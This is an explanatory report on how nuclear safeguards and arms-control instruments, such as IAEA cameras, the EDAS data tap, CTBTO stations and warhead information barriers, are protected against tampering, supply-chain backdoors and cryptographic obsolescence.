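The Next Generation Surveillance System camera, which replaced the IAEA's older cameras, combines several of these protections. Its anodised aluminium housing shows cuts, and optical fibres in the walls detect penetration. Inspectors can also put a seal on the outside. According to the IAEA, a secure core inside the housing contains the critical electronics, the optical sensor and the cryptographic secrets. An active mechanism protects the core, and tampering with the housing destroys the keys, as Sandia National Laboratories'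 *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) explains.

The optical sensor has to be in the core because the camera signs whatever the sensor sends it. If the sensor were outside, someone could unplug it and supply old pictures, which the camera would sign as new.

The camera signs and encrypts each image before it leaves the housing, so the equipment that stores and forwards the images does not need the same protection. That equipment has its own tamper-indicating rack, with backup power and further copies of the images. According to the IAEA manual, third parties can install and replace parts outside the core without risking the data's authenticity. This eases one burden of joint use, since a plant's technicians could in principle replace a failed power supply without waiting for an IAEA inspector.

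However, the host still controls the room and its lights. For its older cameras, the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to detect tampering in front of the lens, and it had commissioned a battery-powered lamp to back up the plant's lighting. Johnston and Maerli called the protection of cameras in a host's building "largely unsolved" in 2003. The new camera, which engineers began developing around 2007, did much to protect the device but could do less about tampering in the room.

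The IAEA's current cameras are also ageing. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, expected the technology to become obsolete and the agency to need new cameras from 2025. By mid-2025, the agency had nearly finished installing the current ones. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists better technology for future cameras among its 17 highest priorities for outside support. The next camera will therefore depend, as the current one did, on what member states and companies are willing to supply.

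### Authorising a device

The IAEA must authorise a device before using it routinely. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a Sandia paper by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, describes the process. Developers build prototypes and try them in working plants, where operators can raise concerns. The IAEA checks that the device meets its requirements, that its measurements are well understood, and that it is secure, reliable and practical to use. Instructions and training must also be ready. Before installing an unattended system, staff in Vienna typically run it for 90 days, the usual time between inspectors' visits, to find early failures and wrong settings.

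These tests establish how a device behaves when nobody is attacking it, while a vulnerability assessment examines what a capable opponent could make it do. Experts gather what they can about the device, work out who will have access to it at each stage, and look for ways to defeat it. They then propose a remedy for each weakness and rank the remedies by cost and effectiveness. Assessors need to think like attackers. In its course on the new camera, Sandia National Laboratories had students work in groups to devise ways of fooling a surveillance system before it taught them how the camera resists tampering. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, likewise urged that assessments be adversarial.

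The IAEA manual requires an independent assessment of every authorised sealing system and every unattended monitoring system. According to Haddal and colleagues, when one country's support programme develops a device, a different country's programme reviews it. Engineers easily overlook weak points in their own designs, and a government that had planted a backdoor (a hidden function that bypasses the device's stated behaviour) could not be relied on to report it. But two allied governments might both want to keep the backdoor. The countries with support programmes include China, Russia and the United States, so the IAEA can choose a reviewer whose interests differ from the developer's.

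An assessment can prove that a device has a weakness but not that it has none. Its result also applies only to the version examined, and Haddal and colleagues recommend a new review after any modification. Authorisation can take several years, so a design that was secure at the start may have known flaws by the time the device reaches a plant.

### Flaws that a seal cannot reveal

Seals and enclosures do not reveal a flaw that was already in the device when an inspector closed it. Haddal and colleagues therefore follow equipment from the first list of requirements to disposal and ask who could interfere with it at each stage. They did not test any particular IAEA device, and they acknowledge knowing little about how the agency's equipment is manufactured and shipped. Their paper identifies where attacks could happen but does not show that any have.

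Someone can weaken a device before it is built. An insider might add a requirement for an unnecessary Bluetooth connection, perhaps without realising whom this will help. Haddal and colleagues advise designers to specify what a device must not be able to do as well as what it must do. They also warn against disabling unwanted features in software, which can turn them on again, and prefer to disable them in hardware.

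Designers often start from an earlier product and add commercial components, and manufacturers may contract out part of the work. A compromised component can enter at any of these points. The risk is greater because few organisations buy safeguards cameras, so a parts supplier may be able to tell that a particular order is for the IAEA. The paper recommends auditing the factories, vetting subcontractors and keeping the computers that hold the designs off the internet. Hadfi reports that when the IAEA bought its new cameras, it had independent third parties assess how reliable the suppliers were.

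Testing may miss a well-hidden flaw. Haddal and colleagues note that a particular radio signal or GPS position could activate malicious code. A camera could then work perfectly for 90 days in Vienna and malfunction only at one plant. They suggest testing under conditions as close as possible to actual use, repeating tests at the site, and inspecting the hardware for counterfeit or additional parts. An inspectorate could check for such parts by taking apart a random sample of units.

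Equipment can also be altered on its way to the plant, for instance while it waits at customs. Tolk and Zendel require a sealed enclosure whenever an adversary might gain access, including during transport and storage. The Sandia paper advises collecting equipment directly from the manufacturer where possible. For software, it recommends comparing the hash of the delivered copy with one the vendor sends by another route, such as the post. This detects changes made in transit but not changes made by the vendor, who would calculate the hash from the altered software.

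Most organisations' equipment is fairly safe once installed on their own premises. IAEA equipment is at greater risk after installation, because it stands in the host's building and the host knows exactly which device to attack. Repairs create another opportunity for tampering, and Haddal and colleagues advise against sending equipment back to the vendor unless necessary. They also suggest using different systems to observe the same activity, so that a flaw in one is less likely to go unnoticed.

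A device is still a security risk after the IAEA retires it. Someone who retrieved a discarded camera could study its seals and settings, and might learn whether inspectors had noticed an earlier attack. Haddal and colleagues recommend erasing the data and software and keeping custody of the equipment until it is destroyed.

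## Signing the data and copying an operator's signal

Enclosures and seals protect a reading only while it is inside the instrument. The reading then crosses the host's building, and often the public internet, on its way to Vienna. The 2011 IAEA manual describes how the agency protects it in transit.

### From the sensor to Vienna

The camera above the spent fuel pond takes images at an interval the IAEA has chosen and attaches the time and a running number to each. The clock needs as much protection as the images because inspectors compare them with the operator's log of fuel movements. An operator who could shift the clock by an hour might pass off an undeclared transfer as a declared one.

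The camera signs the image, as counter 17 signed its record, and encrypts it, scrambling it with a key so that only the intended recipient can read it. An eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of each message, which could reveal what triggers the camera. One remedy in the manual is padding, extra data that conceal the message's true length.

A computer at the plant collects files from the cameras, seals and radiation detectors and sends them to Vienna through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection over the internet. The IAEA uses commercial equipment for this network. Independent assessors examined some of the sites and concluded that the equipment there appeared properly configured.

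The manual divides the traffic into three types:

- Verification data include images, seal status and detector counts. Inspectors review them every few weeks, and may base their conclusions about a facility only on data of this type.
- Technical data describe the equipment's condition, such as its temperature, battery charge and any signs of tampering. Staff normally check them daily, so that they can deal with a fault or an intrusion quickly.
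- Control data travel towards the instrument. They set its clock, change how often it takes pictures and update its software.

The IAEA keeps technical data about a fault secret until somebody has fixed it. An operator who knew that a backup battery had failed, for example, would also know when cutting the main power would disable the device. The IAEA may also have to withhold measurements until the instrument's next calibration, because anyone who studied the instrument's errors for long enough might be able to predict them. Forged control data could do the most damage, because a false command could install software that lets a camera sign altered images from then on.

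Operators can also sign their declarations, encrypt them and email them to a "safeguards mailbox" in Vienna, using keys from a certificate authority that both the state and the IAEA trust. With a reliable time stamp, the signature shows when the operator made the declaration and prevents the operator from disowning it later. This helps the IAEA enforce its rule that operators make their declarations before they see the agency's readings.

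States have the right to know what kind of information leaves their plants and to have it encrypted in transit. Encryption keeps a plant's secrets from outsiders, but it also prevents the host state from reading what the camera sends. A host worried about hidden collection therefore has to rely on its own certification of the device.

The Next Generation Surveillance System, still new when the manual appeared, has three layers of cryptographic protection. The IAEA now collects more than a million pieces of encrypted data from its cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. The larger change since 2011 is that the signature algorithms most equipment of that period used now need replacing.

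### Keys for a shared camera

When the IAEA and Euratom share a camera, both need to check its signatures. In the simplest form of data authentication, the camera and the receiver hold the same secret key. If both inspectorates had that key, either could forge images, and neither could prove to the other that an image came from the camera. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the private key, ideally generated by the camera, can stay inside it while both inspectorates check signatures with the public key.

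The inspectorates can share encrypted images without sharing a private key. The camera encrypts each image once with a temporary key, then encrypts two copies of that key, one with each inspectorate's public key. Each inspectorate uses its own private key to recover the temporary key and open the image. A third copy would give the state authority access.

Authority to command the camera is harder to divide. Anyone whose commands the camera accepts might be able to change its software or replace its keys. If only the IAEA can send commands, Euratom has to trust the IAEA not to misuse them. If both can, either could alter a device whose evidence the other relies on. The partners could set the camera to require both their signatures for any command that affects its images or keys, but an urgent repair would then have to wait for both to sign. Under a joint-use arrangement, the IAEA approves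 every update, but this rule is secure only if the camera rejects commands the IAEA has not signed.

### A junction box in the operator's line

An operator's instruments may produce useful data but not sign it. Where inspectors cannot add their own instrument, as on a crane or a weighing platform with no room for one, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) can copy the operator's signal. The United States Department of Energy and Euratom began planning EDAS in 2006 and demonstrated the idea in 2010, according to a timeline by Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*. Sandia National Laboratories then built a new version with the European Commission's help.

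Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues explain in *Enhanced Data Authentication System* that the inspectors needed a complete and exact copy of everything on the line, with proof of where it came from and protection from eavesdroppers. They also needed to be able to interpret the data as the operator did, because an accurate copy of the messages "off" and "on" would mislead them if the operator had privately reversed their meanings. Above all, the operator required that the box never delay, drop or change the original signal, even if the box failed. It also wanted to be able to bypass the box at any time.

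Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues describe the resulting box in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*. It measures 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres and sits in the cable between an instrument and the operator's computer. The operator's wires run through it unbroken, so the signal still flows if the box loses power. A small side circuit senses the voltage on each wire through a resistor, which limits the current the box can draw from the line.

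The copied signal then crosses an isolation barrier. No electrical conductor connects the two sides, and the circuits pass data only from the operator's line to the inspectors' electronics. A fault or a deliberate command on the inspectors' side should therefore not be able to reach the operator's instrument. Because this protection is physical, the operator does not have to trust the software on the inspectors' side.

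Beyond the barrier, a cheap commercial computer handles the copy in these steps:

- It collects the incoming data into a packet, which it closes when the packet reaches a set size or a set time has passed.
- It labels the packet with the time and the identity of the box.
- It signs the packet with a private key that it generated itself from random electrical noise.
- It encrypts the signed packet and sends it to the inspectors' computer, which decrypts it and checks the signature.

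The box doesn't interpret the data, so it can copy a short burst from a barcode reader as easily as a continuous stream. It also sends regular "heartbeat" messages to show that it is still working.

The prototype sent its public key to the inspectors' computer over the new connection itself, so if someone had substituted a false box before that first connection, the computer could have accepted the false box's key. An inspector can prevent this by recording the genuine key by hand when installing the box, or by obtaining a certificate for the key from someone the inspectorate trusts.

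### Laboratory tests and nine months at Springfields

Sandia first fed the prototypes simulated data at speeds from 300 to 115,200 bits per second and compared the copy with the original byte by byte. It also switched the prototypes off during transmission and tried to send data back into the operator's line. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, reports that the prototypes passed every test and that the engineers fixed the software bugs they found during testing.

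The box could still occasionally misread a bit, because it and the instrument keep time with separate clocks, which drift apart. A misread bit might not matter in the last digit of a weight, but it could turn a P in a barcode into a Q. Ordinary equipment can often correct such an error by having the sender repeat the message, but the operator does not allow this box to send anything. Months of testing never produced the error, but the two sides' requirements conflict here, and Thomas and colleagues expected an inspectorate and an operator to negotiate over it.

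The field trial ran from March to November 2015 at the Westinghouse Springfields plant in northern England, which makes nuclear fuel. Uranium arrives at the plant in large steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine. Sandia and Euratom put one box on the line from a barcode scanner at the gate where cylinders enter and leave, and another on the line from a scale. Euratom's inspectors could attend to the equipment only during scheduled visits, a few days each month.

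Over nine months the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that every item matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

The trial also revealed faults, which Hymel and Thomas (2016) list in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*. The clock reset whenever the box lost power, which undermined the time stamps. The box could not detect whether someone had unplugged the operator's cable or was sending data along wires that it did not monitor. It also lacked a tamper-indicating enclosure, so anyone who opened it could get at its keys. Euratom praised the copying as secure, but the trial did not show that the box could withstand an operator who wanted to cheat, and Sandia's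 laboratory tests did not include such an attack either. Thomas and colleagues thought an inspectorate might want its own vulnerability assessment before accepting the system.

A single weighing told inspectors little, since they did not know whether the cylinder was arriving or leaving, or how full it was. Repeated weighings of the same cylinder are more useful. If a cylinder weighs 14,000 kg on 2 March and 2,500 kg when its barcode next appears on 20 March, it probably arrived full and left nearly empty, leaving 11,500 kg of UF6 in the plant. Inspectors could add up such differences to estimate how much uranium the plant processes, and could also estimate which cylinders are still inside. The trial confirmed that combining the weight and barcode data gave a fuller record of activity at the gate. An operator may regard some of that record as commercially sensitive, even if no single weight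 is.

Sandia corrected the known faults in a third version. According to Hymel and Thomas, its clock has a backup battery and should drift by no more than about two and a half minutes a year. The box detects disconnected cables and activity on unused wires, and it destroys its keys in about 50 microseconds if its tamper circuit responds. In a batch of ten, the parts would have cost a little under $400 per box.

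In December 2016 Sandia was discussing EDAS with companies, one of which was evaluating it under licence. The latest public reference to it is a 2017 software record, Sandia National Laboratories' *Enhanced Data Authentication System v. 2.0*. No public evidence shows that Euratom or the IAEA adopted EDAS for routine inspections, although the IAEA had treated developing such techniques as highly urgent.

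### False data before the tap

A junction box shows only that the data came from the point where the inspectors tapped the line. At Springfields that point was the output of the weighing terminal, a small computer that turns the scale's signal into a weight. If someone had reprogrammed the terminal to subtract 100 kg from a full cylinder, the box would have signed the false weight. The signed weight would also have matched the operator's records, because both came from the same terminal. That 100 kg of UF6 would contain about 68 kg of uranium.

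Someone could alter the data at any device between the sensor and the EDAS box, before the box signs them. Thomas (2016), in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*, therefore advises placing the box as close to the sensor as possible. At Springfields, the scale sent weights to the terminal continuously, but the terminal passed one on only when the plant's system requested it. A tap between the scale and the terminal might have recorded weighings that the operator never requested or logged.

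Thomas and colleagues say they agreed on the tap's position with the operator after weighing considerations they do not list. Moving a tap closer to the sensor requires the operator to disclose more. It also gives the inspectors rawer data, which they must convert into a weight themselves, using calibration figures that may also come from the operator. The box reads only digital signals, so it must be placed after the electronics that digitise the measurement.

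Even with a tap at the sensor, the operator could put a different cylinder on the scale or attach a false barcode. Thomas presents the system as a supplement to independent instruments, not a replacement for them. Inspectors could reweigh a few randomly chosen cylinders on equipment they control. If those weights agreed with the signed copies, inspectors could trust the hundreds of weighings they had not repeated more, provided the operator could not predict which cylinders they would choose.

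The copied data could then help inspectors investigate a discrepancy or fill a gap in their data when one of their own instruments fails. Thomas also suggests using the boxes to monitor the ports through which technicians configure safeguards equipment, which could reveal an unexpected change to its settings or built-in software.

### The nuclear-test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on data authentication across a network of stations on the territory of the states they help to monitor. This network, the International Monitoring System, detects nuclear explosions from vibrations, sounds and airborne radioactive particles. The treaty has not entered into force, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already collects the data and gives all signatories access to them.

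If a station shared a secret key with all the recipients of its data, any of them could forge that data. The 1996 Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for multilateral monitoring and advised using it at every critical station. Such a system also needs a way to create, distribute and cancel keys, and Craft proposed a design for this in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*.

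Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network authenticated its data. Each station generates its keys inside a security token, a small device designed to keep the private key inside it. The station sends the public key to a certificate authority, and recipients obtain the resulting certificate from a shared directory. They use lists of cancelled certificates to identify keys they should no longer accept. The data centre in Vienna and the national centres check each signature, and the Vienna centre excludes data that fail the check when it looks for explosions.

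Station staff still do part of this work. In April 2026 the CTBTO trained them to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them, according to CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. The security token limits what staff can do with the private key, but they also have physical access to the sensors. The equipment is in locked rooms or cabinets with switches that report intrusions, and analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. A large explosion shakes the ground at stations in many countries, so a host that falsified one station's record would risk contradicting the others.

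A host can stop sending data even if the data are signed. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian military test site near the White Sea killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Air samples from nearby monitoring stations might have shown which radioactive substances escaped, giving clues about the weapon. Russia hosts and operates seven of these stations.

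The Fiji Times reported that the two stations nearest the blast, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. Bilibino and Zalesovo followed on 13 August. Webb (2019) reports in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* that only two of the seven were still sending data that day, so a fifth would also have been silent, perhaps for another reason. Two more had resumed by 20 August. The CTBTO confirmed that day that at least one was sending again, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019).

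Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Arms Control Wonk's *Guest Post* (2019) doubted that several independent detectors would fail together. A fault in a shared network could explain simultaneous failures, but the timing was also suspicious. In a simulation that the CTBTO's head published, the plume from the explosion reached Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August. Bilibino fits this pattern less well, because it is in Russia's far east, beyond the area the simulation showed.

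Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center, told DW that Russia had apparently stopped transmitting to keep information about the release from others. She thought the stations had probably continued recording. Russia's deputy foreign minister did not admit that Russia had stopped transmitting deliberately, but said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that weapons development lay outside the CTBTO's mandate. The evidence makes a deliberate shutdown plausible but does not prove it.

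If Russia lacked the stations' keys, signatures could have prevented it from substituting altered data, but they could not have stopped it from withholding data. If the stations kept signing their measurements while disconnected, the CTBTO could still check the signatures once the data arrived, though by then it might be too late to investigate. The CTBTO also could not be sure that each detector had sampled outside air, since the host operates the equipment that draws the air in.

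### Replacing keys in old equipment

Monitoring equipment can remain in place for decades, but the cryptography that protects it may not stay secure that long. The EDAS prototypes and the test-ban network used signatures based on elliptic curves. These are short and quick to compute, but a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. RSA has the same weakness, and longer keys would give either one little lasting protection. New "post-quantum" algorithms rely on mathematical problems that researchers believe quantum computers cannot solve efficiently.

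A broken algorithm affects encryption and signatures differently. An adversary can copy encrypted traffic today and read it once the cipher is broken, which matters if a plant's production figures will still be sensitive in 15 years. A signature that an inspector checked in 2026 is still genuine if somebody breaks the algorithm in 2040, but anyone who could then derive the private key could forge readings, including backdated ones. An inspectorate can guard against backdated forgeries by keeping its own protected archive of what it received and when, but it cannot rely on new signatures from a device that still uses the broken algorithm.

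Government warnings about this became more urgent in December 2026, when three United States agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) also found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for faster change, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

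A presidential order from June 2026 requires US agencies to use post-quantum methods in their most important systems for exchanging keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and gives them until 2035 to finish the rest. The White House's *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. These deadlines don't bind the IAEA, but according to its 2011 manual, it follows the recommendations of standards bodies, including the American one, and chooses key lengths based on how long the data need protection.

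Changing a camera's key remotely is straightforward while the old signature algorithm remains secure. The camera generates a new key pair, signs the new public key with its old private key and sends it to the inspectorate in Vienna, which checks the signature, issues a certificate for the new key and cancels the old one. This method is no longer safe once an attacker can forge the old signatures, because they could send their own key with a signature that appears to come from the camera. Someone then has to visit the plant, examine the camera and record its new key in person, which would be a considerable task for more than a thousand cameras.

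The camera also has to verify commands from the inspectorate, so it needs the inspectorate's new public key. If the inspectorate replaced only the camera's signing key, an attacker who could forge old-style commands might still install false software. The root key and every certificate below it have to be replaced for the same reason.

Some devices may be unable to run the new algorithms. The shortest signature under ML-DSA, an American post-quantum standard, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with about 70 for the elliptic-curve signatures in the EDAS prototype. A camera on a fast cable can send the extra data, but a small battery-powered seal that reports by radio may struggle. Other devices perform their cryptography in a chip that engineers cannot reprogram. The NSA warned that buyers who neglect this when ordering equipment may face costly hardware replacement. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges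 faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

The new algorithms may also need replacing. Some of them depend on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Days before the American warning, the AI company Anthropic published results from one of its models. Anthropic said the results had no practical effect on today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in such lattices. The NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged. It also urged operators to build systems that can switch algorithms, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. A camera that may spend decades in a plant would therefore need spare memory and processing power for an algorithm not yet chosen.

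## Instruments that two rival states must both trust

The instruments described so far produce readings that the host has agreed to let inspectors see. Nuclear-armed states refuse to share such readings of their warheads, because the radiation reveals which materials a warhead contains, how much of each, and something of how they are arranged. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) calls such information a military secret and reports a widespread view that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing it.

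Most arms treaties have avoided the difficulty of finding instruments both sides trust by counting missiles and bombers, as *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains. New START, the last such treaty between Russia and the United States, has expired. A future treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object offered for dismantlement is a real warhead. According to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), distrust of the equipment has kept states from using measurements to confirm warheads in arms control. The evidence on such equipment therefore comes from prototypes, laboratory tests and exercises.

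### The last party alone with the device

The host must certify that the instrument leaks no secrets, and the inspectors must authenticate it to be sure that it gives true answers. As with the camera in a civil plant, each side's private examination gives the other a reason to look again, because whichever side was last alone with the detector could have altered it. The host could add a switch that makes the detector approve a dummy warhead, and the inspectors could add a chip that records the real warhead's radiation.

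In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), MacArthur, Hauck and Thron of Los Alamos expect both sides to insist on being the last to inspect the instrument in private. The host is likely to get its way, because a leaked weapon design cannot be made secret again, while inspectors who doubt a result can refuse to accept it. MacArthur and his co-authors think the host's advantage is limited because the inspecting state can veto the instrument's design and, under a reciprocal treaty, the host will soon be the inspector.

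Kouzes and Fuller (2001) point out in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* that engineers in their own laboratory can trace signals and make measurements that aren't possible when the two sides briefly inspect the detector together just before using it. The inspectors may not be able to examine it afterwards, because it may still contain secret data from measuring a warhead.

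### A reading reduced to yes or no

An information barrier lets a detector take a full measurement while showing the inspectors almost none of it. The detector and its computers, which run simple software, sit inside shielding and locked cabinets, and the only output is a few red or green lights. In many designs, each light shows whether the item has an agreed property, called an attribute, such as containing more than 2 kg of plutonium. The machine determines this by comparing the secret measurement with the agreed threshold.

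A machine built at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, tested whether a canister held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kg, and whether it had less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. Plutonium in Russian and American weapons meets this last condition. A canister holding 3.5 kg with an isotope ratio of 0.07 and one holding 2.5 kg with a ratio of 0.09 would both get green lights on all three tests, so inspectors could not tell them apart.

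Inspectors can still learn a secret from yes-or-no answers if they can ask enough questions. If they knew that a mass was between 0 and 8 kg and could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers from an exact instrument would narrow the range to about 8 g, because each answer halves it. The two sides therefore have to fix the thresholds beforehand, and the machine must offer no way to change them.

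Broad thresholds protect the warhead's design but weaken the evidence, because a plain lump of suitable plutonium passes as easily as part of a warhead. Some barriers instead compare each item with a template, a stored measurement of a reference item. This test is more specific, but the inspectors must be sure that the reference item was a real warhead, perhaps by picking one at random from those mounted on missiles. The template is also secret, so the two sides must agree on how to store it.

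The barrier also hides the data inspectors normally use to judge whether a detector is working, such as the full radiation spectrum. Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, considered the case where the host owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room. "You can design a machine that always gives you a green light", he said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

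### Supply by the inspectors or by the host

In most IAEA inspections, according to MacArthur and his co-authors, the inspecting side designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host then certifies it. Hosts can accept this at civil plants because the readings are seldom secret. With a warhead, the host would be letting a rival's electronics measure one of its most closely guarded secrets, and would have to make sure that no part of them stored or transmitted anything. Kouzes and Fuller, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, therefore thought that the host would most likely supply the equipment for sensitive items.

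Inspectors have to look for a backdoor, or "hidden switch", that makes the machine pass a false item. An unusual sequence of button presses or a weak extra radiation source inside the container could trigger it, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. Kouzes and Fuller recommend simple parts, complete documentation and software that inspectors can rebuild from its source code and compare with the installed copy.

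Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which looked for ways to let the IAEA monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the initiative, recounts in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the partners considered having the agency confirm that each item was a warhead or a warhead component. They settled for accepting secret forms of plutonium without establishing what the items were.

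*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the AVNG, a machine that the technical experts specified. It combines a gamma-ray detector with a neutron detector. Its computers have no hard drives, and they keep secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone opens the machine during a secret measurement, a separate "watchdog" circuit cuts the power.

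Inspectors usually test a detector on samples like the items they intend to measure. For the AVNG, such samples would also be secret, so inspectors could use only non-secret plutonium, which might be quite unlike the real items. The AVNG therefore has an open mode, which displays all the data from a non-secret sample, and a secure mode, which shows only the lights. Tests in open mode are useful only if the machine measures exactly the same way in both modes.

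Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, explain how the designers tried to prevent the measuring computer from adjusting its answers to the mode. A separate computer senses the type of container and controls the mode, and it cannot pass any information to the measuring computer, which therefore has no way of detecting the mode. But the measuring computer still receives data from the radiation detectors, so a dishonest builder could program it to respond differently to a particular source.

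Two earlier American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes, because the barrier also hid the diagnostic information from them. Langner and colleagues suggested a display of error codes that only the host could see, with a one-way link to assure the inspectors that the host was not using the display to tamper with the machine.

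Sarov's engineers built the AVNG and demonstrated it in June 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. The machine was in a secure area, so the American observers sat in a conference room with a telephone line to the operators. Each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's measurements. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe in *AVNG System Demonstration* how the observers checked that the video was new. They handed over an object that the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera, and once chose which plutonium sample to measure next.

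The lights were correct every time, and the machine shut down as intended when the operators opened a door or cut the power. But Kondratov and colleagues describe only one plutonium measurement in secure mode, on a known sample whose container the operators had disguised as secret. Their list of measurements also omits one of the four plutonium samples. That sample weighed 2 kg and had a ratio of 0.10, so it was on both thresholds and would have been the hardest to judge.

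The baggage tags showed when Sarov's staff made the video, but not whether anyone had altered the machine. Thron and colleagues accept that such measures increase confidence without providing certainty.

In its final report in 2002, the initiative's working group said it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing this kind of verification. But the partners had still been arranging contracts to build the AVNG a few months earlier, so the finding was largely a forecast. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that no information barrier had yet satisfied both a host and an inspector. According to Shea, the initiative ended because new governments in Washington and Moscow lost interest, so neither side ever had to decide whether to accept the machine's results.

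### Designing the instrument together

Karpius and Williams (1999), in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, complained that designers of such hardware had mostly treated authentication as an afterthought, which caused serious practical problems. In a joint design, both sides write the specification, and either can reject a part it does not fully understand. MacArthur and his co-authors argue that the two sides want much the same things. Both prefer few parts, full documentation and no "black boxes" from the other side.

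The AVNG was partly a joint design, because American and Russian experts agreed on the specification before Sarov built the machine. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concluded that adversaries can design an instrument together, but only with a lot of work. Early on, the experts met twice a year and held monthly conference calls. Even so, the project lasted so long that many of the staff changed, which delayed it further.

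Luke, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also expects the host to supply the jointly designed equipment, because it has to meet the safety and security rules of the host's plant. The inspectors would then understand the design but would still have to check whether the equipment supplied follows it.

The United Kingdom and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007, in the first such research collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They avoided discussing anything that could help someone make a weapon. Their battery-powered device, built from standard commercial parts, measures gamma rays and shows whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds a threshold.

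*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the two countries tested the barrier in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams. They then made the analysis more accurate and, in 2014, tried it on internationally recognised plutonium standards. They used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory.

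The partners also wrote the software twice. One version is in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read but needs a program called a compiler to translate it for the processor. The other is in assembly code, which is harder to read but corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions, so the inspectors have less translation to check. The partners wanted to know which version would be easier to authenticate, but left their conclusions to later reports.

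Britain and Norway had not settled how to interpret a pass result from an unknown item in a working weapons plant. An exercise in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment had already shown how difficult this could be. Norwegians playing the inspectors could not get plans of the building or learn how the warhead containers were made, so they could not judge whether the host might be able to fool the detector. They never developed a suitable inspection plan. The two governments distinguish trust in another state from confidence that one can catch it cheating, and hold that verification must provide this confidence even where there is little trust. They describe their information barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

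*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host provide the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspectors write the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own hardware for displaying the non-secret result. The host can be fairly sure that the hardware handling the secret data contains no transmitter, but the inspectors must still establish that it runs their program faithfully.

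### Buying from a third party

If the two states buy the equipment from a third party, neither has helped design it. But the supplier of a specially made instrument might have its own reasons to tamper with it. Mass-market products reduce this risk if the seller does not know what the buyer wants them for. Kouzes and Fuller suggest buying a second copy of commercial software anonymously and comparing it with the installed one. This would reveal a version altered for the inspection, but not a flaw present in every copy sold.

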